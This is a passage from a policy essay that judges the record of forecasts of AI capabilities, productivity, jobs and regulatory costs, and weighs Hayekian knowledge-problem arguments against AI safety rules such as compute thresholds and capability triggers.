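Plain extrapolation came closest, while the panel's forecasts were too low and the accelerating curves were too high. But the doubling time has been falling, from about 210 days over the long run to about 110 in METR's latest estimate, so a single straight line fitted to the whole record will also tend to predict capabilities later than they arrive. A regulator who relies on the trend needs to re-estimate it every few months.

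### Forecasts of inputs and publications

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament, with prizes for accuracy, from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into one. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each true value fell within the combined forecast's range of possible values. True values should fall above an unbiased forecaster's median about as often as below it.

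Prieto found no bias across all the questions together, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, but chance could explain that difference.

Prieto doubts that the data support the explanation that AI keeps improving faster than expected while its effects on the world come more slowly. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and several of the fastest had no graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. The number of papers in a given half-year depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after ChatGPT appeared, so they provide little evidence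 of how people forecast computing power once companies began spending heavily on it.

The forecasts had other weaknesses. Only about 70% beat the low bar of treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, and the average score was well below Metaculus's usual level for questions of this type. When a forecast was too optimistic, it tended to be far too optimistic, with the true value falling below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. However, forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

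This record is only loosely relevant to compute thresholds. A lawmaker who sets one wants to know how many developers will train models above a given number of FLOP, which can't be worked out from the speed of supercomputers or the number of papers. Newer forecasts are more relevant, but it is too early to check them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for instance, expects the total capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. That is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108, so the experts may mostly have been repeating a published estimate.

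### Benchmarks and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the most widely read forecasts are far too high, because they treat success on test tasks as success at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares expectations based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on the research tasks AI completes inside their companies. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. At 80% success, the horizons he gets are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for the same model in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as either.

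Naam's conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on September 1. He puts that at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes and Google's about nine.

The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, however, and probably too high. METR measured 27 hours in November at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter. If the true 80% figure is nearer five hours, the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work is about 25-fold, which is still very large and close to the ratio Naam found when he compared the same models.

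Some of the remaining gap comes from how the two sides count time. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced OpenAI employee already knows the code and the people, and might do in 20 minutes what would take a newcomer two hours. If the company's figure uses its employees' time, the same task is much shorter by that measure than by METR's.

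Naam also addresses an objection about impossible tasks. Test designers remove tasks that nobody can do, but employees' requests include unworkable ideas and nonsensical instructions. If a quarter of these requests are impossible, even a perfect worker cannot reach an 80% success rate. Other critics told him that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, might be far ahead of the other two companies.

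Even so, Naam is right that success on tidy tasks carries over poorly to messy ones, and METR agrees. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real jobs and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. In an earlier note, METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) answer "not yet" in *The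 Epoch Brief*.

Most of this is evidence against using the benchmark as a proxy for research ability. A person who correctly predicted METR's figure still made a good forecast. But Naam's criticism applies directly to *AI 2027*, which made predictions about research itself.

Naam's claim about growth matters more for rules than his claim about the current gap. If models improve at real work as fast as they do on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the present rate. A regulator could then treat a benchmark result as an early warning and know roughly how much time she had. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If so, the delay gets longer every month, and a rule tied to benchmark scores would take effect further and further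 ahead of any danger. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle this, and METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though at very different levels, which is evidence against his claim.

The answer could also differ by danger. Breaking into a computer system resembles a benchmark task, because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails and the model can keep trying until it gets in. Guiding a novice through months of laboratory work is much more like the messy jobs on which models fall short.

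### Forecasts of harm

The designer of a capability trigger mostly needs forecasts of test scores, to decide how wide the buffer should be. Those forecasts have usually erred in one direction, which the designer can partly correct by relying on the trend in scores instead of the expert panel's forecasts. A compute threshold requires forecasts of training compute. Few of those have been scored, and if they show any bias, it is in the opposite direction. Both kinds of rule also depend on how much harm a given ability would cause, and there is almost no record of forecasts on that question.

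Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, noted this difficulty before the 2022 tournament began. Feedback is slow, and it is hard to find short-run events that reliably indicate long-run outcomes. The tournament let them test one way around the problem. If the most accurate short-run forecasters also agreed about the risks to humanity by 2100, a government would have some reason to trust their view.

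The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, each participant's accuracy score depends a good deal on luck, which could hide a weak relationship. But at present, neither the people most worried about AI nor the people least worried can cite their forecasting record as a reason to believe them.

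Estimates of extreme risks also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one of the institute's surveys, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave odds of one in some number instead, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. These answers differ by a factor of 750,000, so neither is a safe basis for a numerical rule.

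Forecasts about narrower harms can at least be partly scored. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, and how much that would raise the risk of a man-made epidemic. Most expected AI to reach that level around 2030, but models had done so by early 2025. A law that delayed safeguards until the forecast date would have been about five years late, while one triggered by results on the same test would have taken effect on time. Whether the safeguards were worth having depends on the increase in risk, and a few years without an epidemic would provide almost no evidence of whether the experts had estimated that correctly.

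## How well experts have forecast economic effects

Both sides of the debate over AI rules rely on economic forecasts. Some people want rules because they expect AI to eliminate jobs, and others oppose rules because they expect them to cost too much. Experts' accuracy depends on whether they are forecasting the whole economy, the effect of a technology on work and output, or the cost of a regulation.

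### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12%. In April of the year before, the average private-sector forecast predicted a fall in output for only five of the 153 recessions. By October of the recession year, it predicted a fall for 118.

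In April of the year before, the average forecast pointed to only eight recessions that did not happen. Counting both false alarms and missed recessions, it was right in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, compared with 1,153 for a forecast that never predicted a recession.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the forecasters gave a single growth figure rather than a probability. If a country usually grows by 3% and has a 12% chance of recession, the best single figure is well above zero. But early in the year before a recession, forecasts for the recession year were very close to the average forecast for all years. Forecasters therefore had almost no idea which years would be bad, like the hypothetical panel that gave all ten dangerous abilities the same 30% chance.

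The International Monetary Fund missed 147 of 153 recessions in its forecasts from April of the year before each one. BNN Bloomberg (2019) describes a separate count by the economist Andrew Brigden, which found that the fund had forecast fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year they happened.

When forecasters fail to predict a recession, the reason seems to be more a lack of information than a fear that a false alarm would hurt their reputation. An and colleagues tested this by looking at booms, which should be more pleasant to announce. Forecasters missed those too, and in December of a boom year their growth figures were still about 1.5 percentage points too low.

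The record of recession forecasts matters more for predicting AI's effect on total employment or growth than for writing AI rules, few of which depend on the date of the next recession. To measure that effect, economists need to know what would have happened without AI, and they can't reliably predict the economy even a year ahead.

### Jobs that machines could do

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation. With help from machine learning researchers, they used official job descriptions to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to those labels, using nine features of each occupation, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it required. The model gave a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations,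 and they classed those above 70% as high risk.

Frey and Osborne estimated what computers would be technically able to do after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would automate. Their claim is popularly taken to mean that the jobs computers could do would disappear. The growth in US payroll jobs from about 136 million in 2013 to more than 158 million in 2025 refutes that version. Their original claim is hard to refute because they gave neither a firm date nor a number of lost jobs.

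Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" (2013) treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. In an OECD working paper, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) instead used a survey of individual workers' tasks and found that only 9% of jobs were highly automatable. Many people in "high-risk" occupations spend part of the week on tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with customers.

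The ranking of occupations seems to have been more useful than the headline figure. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), also at the OECD, followed employment in 21 countries from 2012, using a later risk measure that drew on Frey and Osborne's judgments. Employment grew by 6% in the high-risk jobs and 18% in the low-risk ones. Automation may not have caused the difference, but this kind of forecast distinguished the faster-growing occupations from the slower ones. However, Frey and Osborne considered originality an obstacle to automation and ranked writers among the safest occupations, but writing was one of the first things language models did well.

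The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists were among the country's best-paid doctors. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

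Hinton's prediction combined a claim about what AI would be able to do with a claim about radiologists' employment. Radiological AI did improve a great deal. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% without missing more cancers. But radiologists also plan examinations, talk to patients and advise other doctors, and hospitals have been ordering more scans. So even if Hinton had been right about image analysis, hospitals would not necessarily have needed fewer radiologists.

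Some newer forecasts show how much their estimates depend on the speed of adoption. *Workforce in motion*, by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million US workers may have to change occupation over the next decade. The estimate ranges from six million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers automate and how that affects demand for labour.

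### METR's trials with software developers

Forecasters can also be wrong about a technology that already exists. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. The trial recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, each taking about two hours, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

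Becker and colleagues also described the experiment in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and asked them to predict the result. The experts could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer. The table shows the average predictions and the result, converted into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
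| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the developers slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them faster. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI.

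Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much from AI, and they knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complex, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge needed to work on them. The models were also unreliable, so the developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output.

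The trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what similar trials would find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic experiments usually do. Its 95% range for a new trial runs from 55% less time to 193% more. The original trial is therefore good evidence that the experts were wrong about these 16 developers, but weak evidence about programmers in general.

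METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes a speed-up.

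The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured. Task times were also harder to measure, because developers would start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they waited.

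METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up, but that this type of trial can no longer show by how much. If so, the experts who forecast a large speed-up may have been wrong mainly about the timing.

METR has tried other methods, each with its own weakness. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the gain. The developers in the first trial had misjudged even the direction of the effect. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of people using the older Opus 4.6. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up over the older model,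 but the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

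### Why productivity estimates differ so much

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, published one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on the economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a short formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks done with AI × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from a study that rated about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI. Another study, of computer vision, suggested that automating 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer service staff pointed to savings of about 27% in labour costs. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so this amounts to 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% in total over ten years. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because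 the experiments had tested tasks that were easy for AI.

Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that AI could raise US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, or roughly 16% in total. That is more than twenty times Acemoglu's figure, although the two are not strictly comparable because Goldman was forecasting output per worker and its ten years begin only after most firms have adopted AI. The inputs differ most in the share of work affected, which is about a quarter in Goldman's estimate and less than a twentieth in Acemoglu's.

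Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied Acemoglu's formula to numbers from a wider set of studies and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 0.68. The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about each one produce a much larger disagreement about the result. Doubling each of three inputs (the share of exposed tasks, the share worth automating and the cost saving) would raise Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66% to 5.3%.

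Acemoglu's formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries that AI makes possible, which is where many optimists expect the largest gains. He took his estimates of cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, and later models can do more. Nobody will be able to score these ten-year forecasts until the mid-2030s. A lawmaker who reads one should look first at its assumption about adoption, because forecasters disagree mostly about that.

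### Code, apps and missing jobs

Large gains on individual tasks can produce much smaller gains in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first completed lines of code, the second wrote code alongside the developer, and the third worked alone on assigned tasks. The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three, as a multiple of their earlier output.

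| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. In their model, the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Their estimate of 0.25 is low, so extra AI-written code does little to make up for a shortage of human review.

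A low elasticity limits the gain even if AI does its part of the work for nothing. Suppose that this part originally accounted for a share s of total cost, and that the human part stays the same. With an elasticity of σ below 1, output can grow by a factor of at most

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If AI takes over work that made up half of the original cost, and the elasticity (σ) is 0.25, output can rise by no more than 26%, however much code AI writes. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could double.

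The study isolates AI's effect fairly well, though not as well as a randomised trial. Developers tend to adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with an equally active developer from one year earlier. They also checked that adopting two non-AI coding tools had little effect. Anything else that changed between the two years could still distort the comparison. The figures cover only public projects, and the release figure covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI.

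Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. This evidence isolates AI's effect much less well because it only tracks totals over time.

Other researchers have found smaller gains from earlier tools. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a study by Daniotti and colleagues, who estimated that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for more of their code, but only experienced ones became more productive. Becker and colleagues had noted that most earlier research instead found the largest gains among novices.

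The evidence on employment is weaker still. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The report found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers had never been hired, and few had lost a job.

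A gap between employment and its earlier trend doesn't show what caused the gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of sectors and trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, counts twice as many missing jobs in finance, information, and professional and business services. He doubts that the technology industry's earlier overhiring explains the shortfall, because the information sector accounts for only about 246,000 of the missing jobs.

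The timing suggests that AI does not explain the whole gap. Employment in the core white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 1.9% by early 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that November, so AI is very unlikely to have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Output in these sectors kept growing as employment fell, which is consistent with AI replacing workers but also with firms cutting staff they had never needed.

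The institute's figures on entry-level jobs are somewhat more informative because they compare industries. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI use was widespread, while it barely changed across the whole economy. But the industries that use AI most may also have hired most heavily during the pandemic, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

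### What regulation costs

Opponents of AI rules also make forecasts, such as Sacks's warning about small developers. The best evidence on the accuracy of such forecasts comes from older pollution and workplace safety rules, for which researchers have compared predicted costs with actual ones.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examines 28 rules, most of them from the US agencies responsible for the environment and for workplace safety. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only three.

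The total cost of a rule is roughly the cost of each improvement, such as removing a tonne of pollution, multiplied by the number of improvements. For most of the US rules, the agencies were about as likely to underestimate the cost per improvement as to overestimate it. Their more common error was predicting too many improvements, because some firms were already cleaner than the agencies had assumed and others didn't fully comply. A rule that costs less because firms don't fully comply also does less good, so this part of the overestimate isn't an argument for regulation.

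Forecasters also overestimated costs because firms often found cheaper ways to comply than anyone had foreseen, especially when a rule set a price or a limit and let them choose the method. Before trading in sulphur dioxide permits began in the United States, forecasts of their price ranged from a few hundred dollars to $1,500 a tonne. In the 1990s permits usually sold for less than $200, partly because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal more attractive to power stations. Agencies also get much of their cost data from the firms they plan to regulate, which have a reason to give high figures.

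Later reviews have qualified the finding. In 2005, the White House's Office of Management and Budget examined 47 rules and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate costs and, more often, benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency published a few case studies of its own rules in 2014. These suggested that it tended to overestimate costs, but it had too little data from firms to be sure.

This record gives lawmakers a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI rules will be ruinous, just as Hinton's mistake is a reason to distrust confident predictions of mass unemployment. Developers would probably find cheaper ways to test models once a law required testing. But the record does not show that AI rules would be cheap, because the retrospective studies count what firms spent on compliance and leave out products that rules kept firms from developing. Many critics of AI regulation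 worry mainly about those lost products, and researchers have hardly tested whether anyone can forecast them.

### Rules for abilities and rules for economic effects

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve and expected its economic effects too soon. The evidence on economic effects is thin, consisting mainly of Hinton's prediction, which people remember because it failed, and the expert forecasts for METR's first trial. Frey and Osborne did not predict job losses, and the productivity forecasts cannot be judged yet. The pattern also has exceptions, since Hinton overestimated what the technology itself would be able to do.

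There is good reason to expect economic effects to lag behind gains in test scores. Test scores can jump the day a developer releases a new model, but a gain in national output requires many firms to reorganise their work around what the model still can't do. A law that started paying for mass retraining in 2028, because experts expected mass unemployment by then, could easily start too early. Lawmakers could instead tie the payments to employment figures.

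Rule-makers would be wise not to require proof that AI caused job losses, since the dispute over the missing white-collar jobs shows how long proving this could take. For effects inside AI companies, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital.

Dangers from AI may arrive quickly even if its economic effects are slow. AI can raise national output only if thousands of firms use it well, but a single group could use it for a cyberattack. Attackers face bottlenecks too, such as the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon, but a bottleneck can hide how close a large change is. In the formula above, with an elasticity of 0.25, automating the tasks that made up half of the original cost raises output by at most 26%, and automating 99% raises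 it by a factor of at most 4.6. Once AI can do all of the work, the formula puts no limit on output. Several years in which better models made little practical difference would therefore be weak evidence that the next model will make little difference too.

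## The knowledge problem and what it says about rules

Some critics of regulation would object to government planning even if its forecasters had an excellent record. They rely on the knowledge problem, the economists' argument that a central authority cannot gather the dispersed and tacit knowledge that good decisions require. Economists developed this argument with governments that set prices and production targets in mind. A government needs to know much less to write a safety rule for AI models, so the argument may not apply.

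### What a planner cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic statement of the knowledge problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Nobody, he wrote, knows everybody's wants and every available resource. If one person did, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. But each person has only a small part of the knowledge, and the parts are incomplete and often contradict each other.

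Hayek was thinking mainly of everyday facts about a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. He allowed that scientific knowledge is different, and that a well-chosen group of experts may have the best command of it, though somebody still has to choose the experts.

Hayek thought a government could not gather what everyone knows by asking them to report it. People would have to turn their knowledge into statistics, and statisticians produce totals by treating different things as the same. A ministry might learn that the country has 4,000 idle lathes without learning which of them could cut a particular part by Friday. Circumstances also keep changing, so a ship may leave before the ministry decides what to load on it. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision.

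That person knows her own circumstances but not everyone else's, and prices help make up for what she doesn't know. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and people who use tin start to economise, without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the people who use those also adjust. Hayek was impressed that tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction without anyone giving an order, though he didn't think the adjustments were perfect.

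In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek applied the argument to prediction. In some complicated systems, frequencies can replace facts about individuals, so an insurer doesn't need to know how each customer drives. In an economy, the result also depends on how the individuals are connected, so frequencies are not enough. Hayek compared this to a ball game between evenly matched players. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the winner, but nobody can find these things out. A spectator who knows the rules can still predict the kind of play. Hayek called this a pattern prediction and stressed that events can prove it wrong.

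The forecasting record partly fits this distinction. Forecasters of military technology seem to have been better at predicting what would arrive than when, and economists could hardly predict recessions a year ahead. Cost curves fit less well. The price of solar panels depends on the decisions of thousands of firms, yet forecasters can predict it with a simple formula and calculate the margin of error. Hayek himself noted in 1945 that totals are much steadier than the details behind them. A regulator who wants to know how much computation developers will use next year needs only a total, so her task is much easier than the planner's.

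Hayek also complained that economists treat something as important because they can measure it. His example was the link between total spending and employment, which had good statistics behind it but which he considered a false guide to policy. Critics of compute thresholds could make the same complaint about FLOP, but benchmark scores are open to it too.

### Discoveries that nobody can list

Hayek's planner lacks knowledge that other people have. In *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process* (1982), the economist Israel Kirzner was more concerned with what nobody has discovered yet. He saw the market as a process for finding mistakes. If sellers charge too much for something, a newcomer can profit by undercutting them, which gives people a reason to look for such chances. Officials have no comparable incentive to look for errors in their own decisions.

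Kirzner thought a worse problem was that controls may block activities that have "not been specifically envisaged by anyone". People see the queues when a government sets the price of bread too low, but if a rule prevents an invention, nobody knows that anything is missing. The studies comparing predicted and actual costs of regulation could therefore count what firms spent on compliance but not the products they never developed.

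The argument is hard to test for the same reason. Any rule might have prevented something valuable, even a rule well worth having. Kirzner gives lawmakers a reason to expect hidden losses, but no estimate of their size to compare with the harm a rule prevents.

He does give them a reason to keep the market open to newcomers, since his process depends on free entry. That reason bears on where to set a compute threshold. According to EconoTimes, David Sacks said that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models. A threshold near the higher figure would let a newcomer experiment with far more computation before any duty applied.

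### Forecasting error and capture

The knowledge problem is different from forecasting error and from capture (an industry gaining influence over the officials who regulate it), though it is easy to confuse with both. Better forecasters and wider margins reduce forecasting error, and independent officials and open procedures reduce capture, but none of these would solve the knowledge problem. Capture plays no part in Kirzner's argument, because he assumed that officials cared only about the public. Even with a perfect forecast of next year's benchmark scores, a regulator would not know what each hospital or factory could do with the models.

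The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* argues that faster computers would not solve the knowledge problem, because calculation was never the planner's difficulty. In an article summarised by the Committee for Justice, a US legal advocacy group, Depp applies Hayek to AI policy and argues that uncertainty is inherent in innovation and that better data and forecasting cannot remove it. This claim is too strong if he means every forecast about AI, because simple formulas have predicted some technological trends well. It is much more plausible for forecasts of what people will use AI to do.

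Sacks warns that a low threshold would give better-funded laboratories an advantage. This warning is about cost and competition, and it could be right even if the regulator knew everything.

### Applying Hayek to AI

In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether AI could succeed where human planners failed. He argues that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would be elected two years later, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, not randomness. Too many factors affect such outcomes, and people influence one another. He concludes that the debate about AI is in important respects the same as the old debate about socialist planning.

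The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes one of Sunstein's examples. In a prediction challenge, 160 research teams applied machine learning to years of unusually rich data about families with unmarried parents, but their predictions of the families' outcomes were only slightly better than chance. Sunstein grants that AI can sometimes forecast better than people, and that a powerful system might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex outcome. Those ranges may narrow as AI improves, but he thinks that for some problems they will never narrow much.

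Economists disagree about how much AI helps planners. Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have fundamentally changed Hayek's problem, even if Hayek was right about decentralisation. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou replies that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, such as organising logistics, but that the basic problem remains.

Sunstein, Acemoglu and Zou all discuss AI as a tool for planners, not rules for AI developers. Their arguments matter for such rules only where lawmakers need to predict how society will respond. But people have long stretched Hayek's argument beyond central planning. Acemoglu notes in *Would AI-enabled communism work?* (Khaleej Times) that for decades Hayek's argument gave people a basis for rejecting all kinds of regulation, including rules on the release of new products.

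The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* uses Hayek to oppose government control of AI, arguing that no federal agency could match the distributed intelligence of a free society. This is a good argument against a government running the industry, but a much weaker one against requiring a safety test before release, because developers would still decide what to build, how to build it and what to charge.

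Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has done the most to turn the argument into a policy for AI. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he defends "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may generally experiment with new technology unless there is a good reason to stop them. He argues that only experience reveals certain problems, so rules written beforehand will restrict harmless products and miss real dangers. He generally prefers remedies that apply after harm, such as lawsuits and product recalls. Under this approach, Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality*, government would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself.

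Thierer told Congress in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) that it should regulate what AI systems do rather than what goes into them. He proposed a temporary ban on new AI rules, during which experts could find out which problems deserved attention. At a minimum, the ban would stop states from regulating the "underlying power or capabilities" of the largest models. This would rule out both state capability triggers and state compute thresholds, so Thierer's position doesn't support replacing one with the other.

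He has kept to this position. In *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* (2026), he backed an Ohio bill that would limit regulation of computational systems and require risk management policies for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites his work to support the view that the instinct to legislate for new technology is usually stronger than the justification for it.

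But Thierer allows an exception that could cover a lot of AI safety policy. He would keep the strictest precautions for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Because these conditions are joined by "or", even an improbable harm would qualify if it were catastrophic. However, he also expects critics to prove the risk with a proper cost-benefit analysis, which nobody can do convincingly for human extinction.

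Thierer puts autonomous weapons inside the exception and the vast majority of AI outside it. Supporters of rules for the most capable models could accept his whole framework and still argue that those models belong inside the exception too. The knowledge problem cannot settle that disagreement, which is about how dangerous the models are.

### Harm to third parties

Prices work well for tin because the people who use it also pay for it. But if a developer sells access to a model that criminals use to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital isn't the developer's customer. Its losses don't affect the model's price, so nobody has a reason to use the model more sparingly. Economists call such harm an externality. Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* notes that researchers have long studied how markets distort the direction of innovation when there are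 externalities.

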